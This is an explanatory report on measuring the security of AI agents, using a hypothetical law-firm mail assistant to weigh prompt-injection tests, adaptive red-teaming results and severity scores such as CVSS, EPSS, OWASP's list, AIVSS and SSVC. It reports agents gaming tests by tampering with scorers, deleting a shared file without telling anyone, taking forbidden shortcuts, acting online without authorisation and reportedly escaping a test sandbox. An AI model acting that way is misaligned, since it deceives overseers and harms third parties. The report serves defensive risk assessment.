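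The framework tests whole agents only through conversation. It starts with mild requests and makes more aggressive ones if the agent refuses. To test for prompt injection, it plants an instruction in a document in the chat and checks whether the agent's reply contains a harmless marker.

This is easy to run and check, but it only partly tests the mail assistant. The planted text arrives in the user's own message instead of through the inbox, where the agent code might label or filter it. An assistant that repeats a marker might still refuse to send a file. Because the framework stops testing for a type of flaw once it has confirmed one case, it produces a list of findings but doesn't measure how often attacks succeed.

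### Attackers who adapt

CAISI tested an agent in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces in which an agent meets planted instructions while doing ordinary tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the tasks to develop new attacks for the agent's model. On tasks they had set aside, the best new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time against the same agent. The new attacks also worked in the three simulated settings they were not designed for.

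The model had looked much safer than its predecessor because it resisted well-known attacks. A reviewer who tests the mail assistant with a standard set of planted messages could easily overestimate its safety for the same reason.

*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a more recent case involving Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An outside firm working for Anthropic ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each and recorded a success rate of 0.00 percent. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried a targeted attack, which worked roughly 60 to 80 percent of the time in a small sample.

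Both results can be right. Zero successes in 720 independent runs would put the true success rate below about 0.4 percent. But if the ten repetitions of each scenario always gave the same result, the firm effectively had 72 observations, and the limit would be about 4 percent. Neither limit applies to kinds of attack the firm didn't try.

Large contests partly solve this problem because many people with different ideas take part. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Kolter, Fredrikson and 14 others, 2025) describes an earlier Gray Swan contest in which participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents. Just over 60,000 attacks succeeded, or about 3 percent. The researchers then built a benchmark from the contest data, and the paper reports success rates near 100 percent on every agent they tested with it. The contest rate was an average over all attempts, including bad ones.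 A real attacker can skip most of the bad ones by starting with attacks that have worked before.

Attacks also carry over between models, mostly from stronger models to weaker ones. The 44 replayed attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in the later contest worked 44 to 81 percent of the time on the other models. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* highlights the same pattern. A reviewer with little time would probably learn most from attacks that have already worked against a strong model.

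Developers' own figures need the same details. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI measured 99.99 percent resistance to direct injection and 97.13 percent to indirect injection, the kind that threatens the mail assistant. If the second figure meant that each planted message had an independent 2.87 percent chance of working, an attacker who sent 24 messages would have about an even chance of at least one success. An attacker who tailored the messages might need fewer.

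### The same code with a different model

In Hao and Tan's study, attacks through images on the same servers succeeded 51.7 percent of the time with GPT-4.1-mini and 22.9 percent with the smaller GPT-4.1-nano. The mail assistant's maker could therefore double or halve its exposure to these attacks by changing the model in one line of a settings file, and no static finding would change.

More capable models aren't always safer. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between models' scores on a hard science test and their resistance to attack, and with only 13 models, that link could be due to chance. The model's developer seemed to matter more. Newer models also differ in resistance. In a November 2026 contest listed on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the share of attempts that broke a model ranged from 0.3 percent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

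The tracker, which Gray Swan launched in December 2026, also measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
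| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These runs contain no hostile message, so a model that almost never cheats in them might still obey one. But cheating can also harm the owner, and a review that tests only for attacks would miss it. In one run that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a large file that another team was using and reported nothing. A mail assistant told to clear the inbox could similarly delete messages it hadn't answered.

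Cheating can also spoil a security test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* covers exercises in which models had to find hidden strings by breaking into simulated systems. All five models took forbidden shortcuts, in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of runs. A tester who checked only whether a model found the string would have overestimated its hacking skill.

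### Untested paths and unrealistic settings

Many tools never run in a test. Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-SandboxScan*, tried to run 100 popular MCP projects automatically and completed a basic scan of 35. Most of the others failed for ordinary reasons, such as missing components or a server that wouldn't start. The unscanned projects may be as dangerous as the rest, so a reviewer should list them as untested rather than clean.

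The team then ran 33 of the 35 again with more varied tool calls. In 12 of them, planted test data showed up in output that a model would read. This isn't always a flaw, since an error message may harmlessly repeat what the user typed. The other 21 aren't proven safe, because Tan and colleagues looked for recognisable pieces of the planted data and would have missed any that a tool had encrypted or summarised.

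The scanner also avoided tools whose names or descriptions suggested side effects, such as writing, deleting or running something. That is sensible with unfamiliar software, but attackers often want to use those tools. Of the 33 projects, 14 had tools that appeared able to contact outside services but never did so during the test.

Artificial settings can make an attack look more or less likely to succeed than it would be in practice. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, attackers saw the whole conversation before writing their planted text and knew which action they had to trigger. A stranger writing to the law firm would know much less, so the contest probably overstates how often a single message would succeed. But the stranger could write again the next day, while participants couldn't follow up after seeing how the agent responded.

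Results also go out of date. When the researchers replayed the contest's attacks, 16 percent worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. An owner who switched to the newer model but relied on the old test would have overestimated how often these attacks worked. A change to the standing instructions, a new skill or an update to the remote mail server can also alter the rate. The tester should therefore log the exact version of each part and repeat the attacks after any change.

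### When the test does harm

A test with live internet access is more realistic, but the agent can then affect people who never agreed to take part. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, August 2026) reported that agents had taken unauthorised actions online during a UK safety evaluation. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the targets as "real people and organizations".

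A closed test environment can also fail to contain the agent. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a group of OpenAI agents escaped from one in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

For the mail assistant, the dummy mail server prevents most of this harm if the copy has no other connection to the outside. The tester should also replace any real passwords or access tokens, because an assistant that finds one could use it. But this isolation can also hide attacks. If the real assistant can also open web links, an attacker might get the file out that way, and a test on a copy with no internet connection would never show it. The tester can build a dummy website to cover that route, but only if they think of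 the route beforehand.

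## Do the scores track real danger?

A severity score is *valid* if it measures what its designers say it measures. Ten reviewers could give the mail assistant's flaw the same score and all be wrong about how dangerous it is. Researchers can check validity by examining whether the score counts what matters and leaves out what doesn't, by comparing it with another measure of the same thing, or by waiting to see whether attackers exploit high-scoring flaws more often and whether those flaws cause greater losses.

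A score can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, two scores designed by the same experts may agree closely yet both be poor guides to what attackers do.

The first test is mostly a matter of argument. Nagaraja and Bahsi, for example, objected that CVSS barely distinguishes three kinds of attack on a healthcare assistant. Checks against something outside the score are more informative:

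| Score | Compared with | What this tests |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | Experts' rankings of flaws, while FIRST was designing it | Agreement with another measure |
| CVSS | Records of which flaws attackers exploited | Prediction |
| OWASP Risk Rating Methodology | CVSS ratings of the same threats, by Moia and colleagues | Agreement with another measure |
| AIVSS 0.5 | Other people's AIVSS ratings, by Aviv and colleagues | Reliability only |
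| SARS, the skill score | CVSS and marketplace labels, by Hossain and colleagues | Agreement with other measures |

Of these comparisons, only the one between CVSS and exploitation records tests prediction.

### Multiplying likelihood by severity

A risk matrix is a table with likelihood on one side, severity on the other and a rating in each cell. OWASP's Risk Rating Methodology uses one in its final step, and *STRIDE-AI* does something similar by multiplying two ratings from 1 to 5. Louis Anthony Cox set out the best-known objections in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008).

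A risk matrix can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose likelihood and loss both run from 0 to 1, and the matrix cuts each scale at 0.5. A risk above both cuts is High, a risk above only one is Medium, and a risk above neither is Low. A risk with a likelihood of 0.51 and a loss of 0.51 is High, and its expected loss is 0.51 × 0.51 = 0.26. A risk with a likelihood of 0.49 and a loss of 1.0 is only Medium, but its expected loss is 0.49, so an owner who fixes High risks first would leave a risk nearly twice as large for later.

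The errors are worse when common risks are mild and rare ones are severe. In the same matrix, a risk with a likelihood and loss of 0.375 each rates Low, with an expected loss of 0.14. A risk with a likelihood of 0.60 and a loss of 0.15 rates Medium, but its expected loss is only 0.09. If likelihood and loss added up to 0.75 for every risk, every Low risk would have a higher expected loss than every Medium one, and the owner would do better choosing risks at random. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. He also estimates that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 percent of randomly chosen pairs of risks, partly because many different risks share a cell.

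Numbered scales add another problem, because the ranking of two risks can depend on which numbers the grades are given. On scales from 1 to 5, a risk with likelihood 2 and severity 4 scores 8, and a risk with likelihood 3 and severity 3 scores 9. Suppose the reviewers decide that the top two severity grades are much worse than the others and renumber the five grades 1, 2, 3, 6 and 10. The first risk now scores 2 × 6 = 12 and the second still scores 9, although the flaws and the order of the grades haven't changed. With *STRIDE-AI*'s bands, the first risk would also move from Medium to High.

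Neither set of labels is wrong, because a severity of 4 means only "worse than 3". The law firm might lose a thousand times as much from a leaked bid as from a leaked lunch invitation, and a scale from 1 to 5 can't represent that ratio.

A matrix also leaves out how much work each repair takes. Making the mail assistant ask the user before it sends a file to a new address might resolve three Medium findings in an afternoon, while one High finding might take months. In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel (2013) reviewed 30 oil and gas papers that recommended matrices and found that the papers didn't discuss the alternatives. The researchers concluded that matrices lead to arbitrary decisions and that better design can't fix this.

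That conclusion seems too strong for a case like the mail assistant. Nobody has data on attacks against this law firm's assistant, so a probability of 0.37 would be as much of a guess as a 3 out of 5, though it would look more precise. Filling in a matrix also makes people discuss likelihood and severity separately, and a partner who knows about the takeover can correct a programmer who knows only the code. Cox recommends using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements behind them. *Recommendations on the Use and Design of Risk Matrices* (Duijm, 2015) offers advice on designing better ones.

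If the estimates are correct, every risk that the crude two-by-two matrix rates High has a larger expected loss than any it rates Low, so its mistakes all involve Medium risks. But reviewers can have the same discussion and record their reasons without multiplying anything.

### Does a high CVSS score predict an attack?

FIRST designed the CVSS Base score to measure severity, not to predict attacks. Whether anyone attacks also depends on how many people use the software, what their systems hold, whether attack code is circulating, and whether attackers have easier options, none of which the Base metrics cover. A flaw in a mail server with millions of users can have the same vector as a flaw in a program with forty users. Researchers still test the score as a predictor because many companies use it to decide what to fix first.

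In *Towards Improving CVSS*, Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2018) criticised this use and argued that the version 3 formula had no formal or empirical justification. The formula turns ordered categories such as None, Low and High into numbers and does arithmetic with them, so it is open to the same objection as the relabelled severity scale. Version 4.0 replaced the equation with groups ranked by experts, which removes some of the arbitrary arithmetic but doesn't make the score a forecast.

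Allodi and Massacci (2014) tested the older version 2 of CVSS in *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies*. They compared exploited flaws with similar flaws that had no record of exploitation, using the method that linked smoking with lung cancer in the 1950s. Fixing a flaw just because its CVSS score was high was no better than choosing flaws at random. Published attack code predicted exploitation much better, and an exploit for sale on the black market predicted it best.

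The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also runs, estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a published flaw in the next 30 days. It uses a model trained on past attacks and on information such as the flaw's age, the vendor, and whether attack code is public. FIRST compared version 3 of EPSS with CVSS on 139,473 flaws, using their scores on 1 October 2023. Over the next 30 days, FIRST's data showed exploitation activity against 3,852 of the flaws.

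| Rule for choosing what to fix | Flaws chosen | Exploited flaws included (recall) | Chosen flaws that were exploited (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7.0 or more | 80,024 (57.4%) | 82.2% | 4.0% |
| EPSS of 10% or more | 3,735 (2.7%) | 63.2% | 65.2% |

The CVSS rule did better than chance here. It selected 57.4 percent of the flaws and included 82.2 percent of the exploited ones, whereas a random selection of the same size would have included about 57.4 percent of them. This doesn't necessarily contradict Allodi and Massacci, who used an older version of CVSS and compared each exploited flaw with similar ones. But the owner following the rule would have had to fix about 25 flaws for every one attackers went on to exploit.

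About two-thirds of the flaws the EPSS rule selected were exploited, but it missed 1,417 exploited flaws, while the CVSS rule missed 686. EPSS is the better choice for an owner who can repair only a few flaws, but an owner who can't tolerate a single intrusion has a reason to fix more than the rule selects. FIRST released EPSS version 4 in March 2025, so the current system's results will differ somewhat from these.

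EPSS is little help with the mail assistant. It covers only flaws with CVE identifiers, so an assistant that a bank builds for its own staff gets no estimate. Its record of attacks also depends largely on sensors that detect known attack traffic, and these may miss a planted sentence in an email because it can be worded in many different ways. Even a perfect forecast of attempts wouldn't include the harm a successful attack would do to the law firm.

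*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compared four systems on the same 600 flaws from four months of Microsoft's security updates: CVSS, EPSS, Microsoft's Exploitability Index and SSVC, which produces a decision about how urgently to act instead of a number. The systems ranked the flaws very differently. CVSS and EPSS can disagree without either being wrong, because CVSS rates severity while EPSS estimates the likelihood of attacks. Disagreement between EPSS and the Exploitability Index is more troubling, since both are supposed to indicate how likely exploitation is in the near future.

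### Votes and incidents in OWASP's 2026 list

OWASP's list for language model applications ranks types of risk rather than scoring individual flaws. Its latest edition, published on 3 August (OWASP, 2026), is a rare attempt to check expert opinion about AI risks against records of what has gone wrong. In a September press release, OWASP (2026) said the new rankings drew on thousands of real incidents, but gave no weights.

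The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Its classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, found enough detail to sort 6,639 of them. The final ranking gave the practitioners' vote a weight of 75 percent and the incident data 25 percent. These weights appear in the list itself, according to ReversingLabs, a software security company that interviewed the project's founder, Steve Wilson. The project leaders wanted the data to be able to change an entry's rank when opinion and evidence were far apart, but didn't want one year of noisy data to override the votes of hundreds of practitioners.

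| Risk | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 |

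The changes in rank since 2025 don't isolate the effect of the incident data, because the votes and some of the definitions changed too. Misinformation, for example, rose two places. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), it had the widest gap on the list between the practitioners' vote, which put it near the bottom, and the incident data, which put it near the top.

Excessive agency means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job needs. It rose three places, but the vote largely matched the data, so it would probably have risen without the data. Unbounded consumption rose four places, the most of any entry. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP attributed this to the cost and effort of dealing with the problem.

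Prompt injection stayed first on the OWASP list, although it would not have made the top ten on the incident data alone. A weighted average of its ranks in the vote and the data can't explain this. With weights of 0.75 for the vote and 0.25 for the data, ranking first in the vote and eleventh or lower in the data gives at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Invicti says the vote and data fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure. If it came second in both, it would get 2.0 and take first place. OWASP presumably combined something more detailed than ranks, such as vote totals, so that a large lead in the vote could outweigh a weak result in the data.

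### Why incident counts can mislead

Infosecurity Magazine quotes OWASP's explanation for the low count: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible, since strong defences can keep the count low even when the danger is real. But the explanation is hard to test, because OWASP could also have taken a high count as a sign of danger. Figures on how many attacks fail, or a comparison between companies with strong and weak defences, would make it more convincing.

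Wilson, however, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Both claims can be true if the defences that work are outside the model, such as limits on what it can send. In that case, the low count is evidence that those limits work, and an agent without them, like the mail assistant, may not have the same protection.

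There are other reasons to expect a low count. The law firm might never notice that its assistant had sent a file to a stranger, especially if the assistant's reply didn't mention it, as happened thousands of times in Gray Swan's contest. If the firm did notice, it might tell only its client. And if the case became public, a classifier that gave each record one category could easily file it under the harm, sensitive information disclosure, instead of the cause, prompt injection.

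Misinformation is much easier to observe. When a lawyer cites an invented case in court, the judge and the opposing side both have reason to point it out publicly. Some of the gap between the two risks may therefore come from what people notice and report.

The word "incident" also covers both flaws and harms. A record in a vulnerability database usually means that somebody, often a researcher, found a flaw, not that an attacker used it. A harm database lists harms that occurred, many of them included because they made the news. The combined total counts public reports. It doesn't measure how often a typical application fails, because nobody knows how many applications there are or how much people use them. It also gives a minor leak the same weight as a ruinous one.

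Mandatory reporting may improve some of this, because it produces a less selective record than voluntary disclosure does. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since 11 September the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn their national response team within 24 hours about a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. But this requirement covers products rather than how a company deploys an agent, so a leak caused by the law firm's overly generous permissions could still go unreported.

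The OWASP project leaders' main advice is to design the surrounding system so that nothing critical breaks when the model is fooled. According to ReversingLabs, they wrote that they could now back this advice with evidence. The incident data supports the idea that agents with broad powers are a common source of trouble. To show that limiting those powers prevents harm, OWASP would also need to compare systems with and without such limits.

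### What a test of AIVSS would need

The published checks on agent scores don't test whether the scores predict real attacks. Neither Aviv and colleagues nor Hossain and colleagues followed the flaws they scored to see which ones attackers used. AIVSS's constants are also still provisional.

A fair test would start with a large set of agent flaws that reviewers scored before anyone knew whether attackers would exploit them. After a year, say, researchers would check which ones attackers had exploited and how much harm the attacks caused. The set has to include flaws that nobody exploited. The Agent Incident Registry's 451 records, for example, could show how agents fail, but they can't show whether low-scoring flaws are safer because they only cover failures.

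Researchers testing severity scores on agent flaws would struggle to find enough exploited ones. In FIRST's comparison, about 2.8 percent of the flaws showed exploitation activity within a month. At that rate, about three of 100 agent flaws would be exploited in a month, far too few to tell a good score from a poor one. The rate for agent flaws may be very different, but researchers would probably still need to follow thousands of flaws, or follow them for several years.

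AIVSS would also have to spread its scores more widely. All of OWASP's examples scored High or Critical, so the labels could do little to separate the flaws that attackers use from the rest, even if the underlying judgements were good. The test should also score the same flaws with both CVSS and AIVSS. If AIVSS predicted attacks no better than the CVSS score it starts from, the ten trait ratings would add work without improving the forecast.

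### BenchRisk, a score openly based on judgement

BenchRisk uses likelihood and severity to assess the benchmarks that people use to compare language models, rather than agent software. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) list 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone who relies on it, and 196 measures that could help. They state that the likelihood and severity scores are expert estimates. Their method is useful here because they applied all three tests of validity to it and reported the disappointing results.

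Each failure gets a severity between 0 and 1 and a starting likelihood of 1, the worst case. Each measure that the benchmark's makers have taken then reduces the likelihood, the severity or both by a set fraction. The benchmark earns points equal to the reduction:

- Points = starting severity × starting likelihood − remaining severity × remaining likelihood

One failure, with a severity of 0.8, is that developers can run a benchmark as often as they like and tune their models to it. AILuminate, a safety benchmark, restricts such runs, which McGregor and colleagues judge to reduce the likelihood of this failure from 1 to 0.3. AILuminate therefore earns 0.8 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.56 points. The points for all the failures of one kind add up to a score, rescaled so that 100 means the benchmark has dealt with every known risk.

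When two measures guard against the same failure, their effects multiply, so if each halves the likelihood, together they reduce it to a quarter. This assumes that each works equally well whether or not the other is in place. Reviewers of agents often assume the same, which can badly mislead them. Two filters on the mail assistant's inbox that each stop half of the planted messages might together let a quarter through, but if both miss the same messages, half will still get through.

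The first test is whether the score covers the right things. McGregor and colleagues tried BenchRisk on three benchmarks without adding to the list of failures. These benchmarks use simulators, which raise problems the list didn't include, such as whether the simulator is properly calibrated. The team marked those problems as outside the current scope.

The BenchRisk paper compared its scores with those from BetterBench, an earlier rating of benchmark quality, and found no significant relationship. It argues that the two measure different things, since BetterBench doesn't assume that developers may try to game a benchmark or that users may skip the documentation. That explanation is reasonable, but it also means the comparison can't support BenchRisk.

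The third test concerned *longevity*, or how well a benchmark should keep its value over time. If the longevity scores are valid, models should take longer to master benchmarks that score well. Only seven benchmarks were old enough and had the human results needed for the comparison. The private version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, had a high longevity score, and models improved on it between 2019 and mid-2024 more slowly than they did on the others. McGregor and colleagues say the sample, which has few high scorers, is far too small for conclusions.

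Five raters who scored one benchmark agreed only moderately, so small differences between scores mean little. Larger ones can be informative. AILuminate scored 75 for longevity and several benchmarks scored 0, and the main reason is easy to check: AILuminate keeps its evaluator private, while most academic benchmarks publish their data. A reader who rejects every one of BenchRisk's severity estimates can still use that fact. (One of BenchRisk's designers also worked on AILuminate, which is another reason to look at the facts behind the score.)

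Judgement-based numbers like these can help people apply their opinions consistently and let others see which assumption to dispute. A benchmark maker who thinks 0.8 is too high for unlimited test runs can argue for 0.5 and recalculate the score. But the numbers can't support claims about frequency or proportion. AILuminate's average score of 74 doesn't mean it has a 26 percent chance of misleading someone, or that it is twice as reliable as Ethics, a benchmark that averaged 37.

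## What can a reviewer report instead of, or beside, a single number?

A reviewer can recommend an action instead of giving a score, or report the score alongside the evidence and the disputed choices behind it. The law firm, for example, has to decide whether to switch the mail assistant off today, repair it next week or leave it until the next update. A score of 7.5 doesn't settle that, and nobody has shown that such a score predicts attacks on agents.

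### Ratings that end in an action

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute created it in 2019 with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, according to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*. The reviewer answers a few multiple-choice questions and looks up the combination of answers in a table to find the decision. In an example from *Using SSVC*, by the institute's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), the priority is "scheduled" if a proof of concept is public, exposure is controlled, attackers can't automate the attack and the human impact is medium.

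CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* suggests four priorities for the people who make or run software:

- **Defer:** do nothing for now, though many organisations will still want a fix within perhaps 90 days.
- **Scheduled:** fix the flaw during normal maintenance.
- **Out-of-cycle:** act faster than usual, at the next opportunity, with extra resources if necessary.
- **Immediate:** use every available resource, and pause normal operations if necessary.

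The mail assistant's maker decides when to write a fix, and the law firm decides when to install it. Because these are partly different questions, the two can set different priorities without either being wrong.

SSVC uses no arithmetic, so it avoids the problem of rankings that change when someone renumbers a scale. But the action in each cell is still an expert's opinion. The Software Engineering Institute lists further testing of the decision trees as future work in its SSVC paper.

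### A draft table for agents

CERT/CC's *AIVSS*, a page on the centre's staging site, adapts SSVC to agents. It has three questions:

- **Exploitation:** Is there no known exploit, a public proof of concept, or active use by attackers?
- **Agentic impact level:** Is the agent a *copilot* under human oversight, a *specialist* with significant autonomy in one domain, or a *prime mover* with broad autonomy?
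- **Systemic impact:** Would a compromise be contained, affect a major business function, or threaten the whole organisation or public safety?

| Agent level | Systemic impact | No known exploit | Public proof of concept | Active exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Contained | Defer | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Copilot | Significant | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Copilot | Critical | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
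| Specialist | Contained | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Specialist | Significant | Scheduled | **Out-of-cycle** | Immediate |
| Specialist | Critical | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Prime mover | Contained | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Prime mover | Significant | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Prime mover | Critical | Immediate | Immediate | Immediate |

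Of the 27 combinations, 1 leads to Defer, 7 to Scheduled, 11 to Out-of-cycle and 8 to Immediate.

The bold cell applies to the law firm's mail assistant. "Public proof of concept" fits because the draft includes any flaw with a well-known method of exploitation, and prompt injection has one. The assistant is a specialist because it handles mail on its own, and losing the client's bid would significantly harm the business.

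There are six ways to change just one answer, and four of them change the action. Evidence of real attacks would make the action Immediate, whereas the same evidence did not change the assistant's AIVSS score of 8.5. The action would be Scheduled if there were no known exploit, if the assistant were a copilot, or if the harm were contained, as on the developer's test account. Calling the assistant a prime mover or the harm critical would not change the action, so reviewers who disagree about either don't need to settle it.

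The agent level can depend on how the reviewer works it out. Suppose the maker required the user to approve every message. The short definition would then make the assistant a copilot, and the action would drop to Scheduled. But CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* recommends deriving the level from three other ratings: the agent's power to act, its connection to its surroundings and its predictability. The assistant's power would now be "constrained", but it would still be "connected", because it remembers past sessions, and "uncertain", because its logs are partial. Those ratings make it a specialist, so the action would stay at Out-of-cycle until the maker also removed the memory or made the assistant's behaviour fully traceable.

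CERT/CC intends reviewers to set this level once for the whole system, so they don't have to decide whether a trait belongs to the agent or the flaw, as they do with AIVSS. However, the draft also defines systemic impact by what the agent can affect. If a reviewer applies that definition literally, all thirty findings in a review of one agent will have the same level and the same systemic impact, and can differ only in exploitation.

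The table comes from ahouseholder (2025), in *AIVSS SSVC 0.1 draft*, a request to add it to the project. In a copy stored in June 2026, the request was still marked as a draft and a work in progress. The page's introduction still reads "TODO WRITE ME". No final version seems to exist, so a reviewer who uses the table should give its version and the three answers as well as the action.

### Deadlines for US agencies

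A similar table without the agent questions is already official policy. On 10 June, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tells federal civilian agencies how quickly to fix flaws. CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* lists the 16 combinations of answers to four questions: whether attackers are known to exploit the flaw, whether the system is publicly exposed, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether they gain partial or total control. The deadlines range from three days to the next major upgrade.

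If an agency used the mail assistant, nobody would be known to exploit the flaw, and an attacker could easily automate the messages. The other two answers are open to argument:

| | Partial control | Total control |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly exposed | 14 days | 3 days |
| Not publicly exposed | 60 days | 60 days |

Strangers can't log in to the assistant, but any of them can send it mail, so a reviewer could defend either answer on exposure. A leaked file suggests partial control, but CERT/CC counts control as total if the attacker can trigger everything the vulnerable component can do, which a planted message might allow. Reviewers using an action table can therefore disagree as much as they do over CVSS.

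Under CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), CISA answers three of the four questions for every flaw with a CVE identifier and leaves the agency to assess exposure. Flaws in an assistant that an agency built for itself would have no identifier, so the agency's staff would have to answer all four. The law firm Wiley warns in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) that the information on automation and control may be incomplete or hard to verify. Wiley adds that the guidance doesn't address flaws with no patch, which is often the situation with prompt injection.

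### Rules that a computer can check

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* fixes every step between a reviewer's answers and the rating. It rates how feasible each MITRE ATLAS attack technique is against a system:

1. An assessor inspects specified files and settings and scores controls from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). There are 62 controls in all.
2. A program turns these scores into a strength for each ATLAS mitigation. The weakest mandatory control limits the result, and where several controls are alternatives, the strongest one counts.
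3. The program rates each technique's feasibility from 0 to 3. If any *core* mitigation is missing, feasibility is 3, the worst rating. It reaches 0 only if every core mitigation is at 3 and every *optional* one is at least 2.
4. The output links each rating to the files behind it.

People decide beforehand which mitigations are core and record the decision in a versioned policy. Suppose the policy makes both human approval and restricted tool use core for the mail assistant. Approval is missing, so the attack's feasibility is 3, however strong the tool restrictions are.

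The framework's designers used a solver, a program that searches for counterexamples, to check four properties of the rules:

- Every rating stays between 0 and 3.
- Every combination of control scores produces a rating.
- The rating always matches the most severe rule that applies.
- Strengthening a control never makes an attack look more feasible.

With 62 controls at four levels each, there are about 2 × 10³⁷ combinations, too many to test individually. The solver ran 302 queries that cover all of them and found no counterexample. This is useful because two people who enter the same control scores under the same policy will always get the same rating, and an auditor can retrace how it was reached.

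The proof doesn't show that the ratings are right, since a program that rated every attack 3, whatever the controls, could pass all four checks. The ratings also depend on the policy. If the policy had made approval optional and the assistant's tool restrictions scored 2, feasibility would fall from 3 to 2 with no change to the code, and both versions of the policy would pass the checks.

The control scores are also human judgements. The two assessors in the paper's test gave the same score 60 percent of the time. If a rating depended on three controls and the assessors' disagreements were independent, they would agree on all three about 22 percent of the time, although their final ratings could match even when their control scores differed.

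The paper tried the rules on five open-source AI projects. Raising a chosen set of controls to 3 lowered a summary index from 198 to 184 for one project and from 324 to 266 for another, but the worst individual technique stayed as feasible as before. These score changes show that the rules respond as designed, not that attacks became harder. Every technique had an impact rating of 2 because a public repository doesn't show where people use the software.

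### What CVSS 4.0 adds to the base score

A reviewer who has to report a CVSS score can still make it more specific by using two optional groups of metrics, which FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* (January 2026) explains. The *threat* group has one metric, Exploit Maturity, which records whether attackers are using the flaw or a proof of concept is public. The *environmental* group lets an organisation replace base metric values with ones that fit its own setup, and state how much the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its data matter.

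The label shows which groups went into a score. According to FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), it should appear wherever anyone displays the number. For the mail assistant, the groups would add the following:

| Label | What the reviewer adds | Law firm | Test account |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS-B | Nothing | Worst-case score | Same score |
| CVSS-BT | Exploit Maturity | Lower, unless attackers are using the flaw | Same as the law firm |
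| CVSS-BE | How much confidentiality matters | High, so no change | Low, so a lower score |
| CVSS-BTE | Both | Only the threat group lowers the score | Both groups lower the score |

The law firm's score doesn't rise for holding a secret bid, because the base score already assumes that confidentiality matters greatly.

Exploit Maturity is hard to apply to prompt injection. CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity* reproduces the definition of "Unreported", which requires no public exploit code, no reported attempts and no public tools that make an attack easier. If nobody has published an attack on this assistant, Unreported arguably fits, even if the reviewer has made the attack work repeatedly in private. The draft agent table would count the same facts as a public proof of concept. The choice can change the score a lot. In one of FIRST's examples, for a network device, marking a flaw as having no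 reported exploits lowers its score from 5.4 to 2.0.

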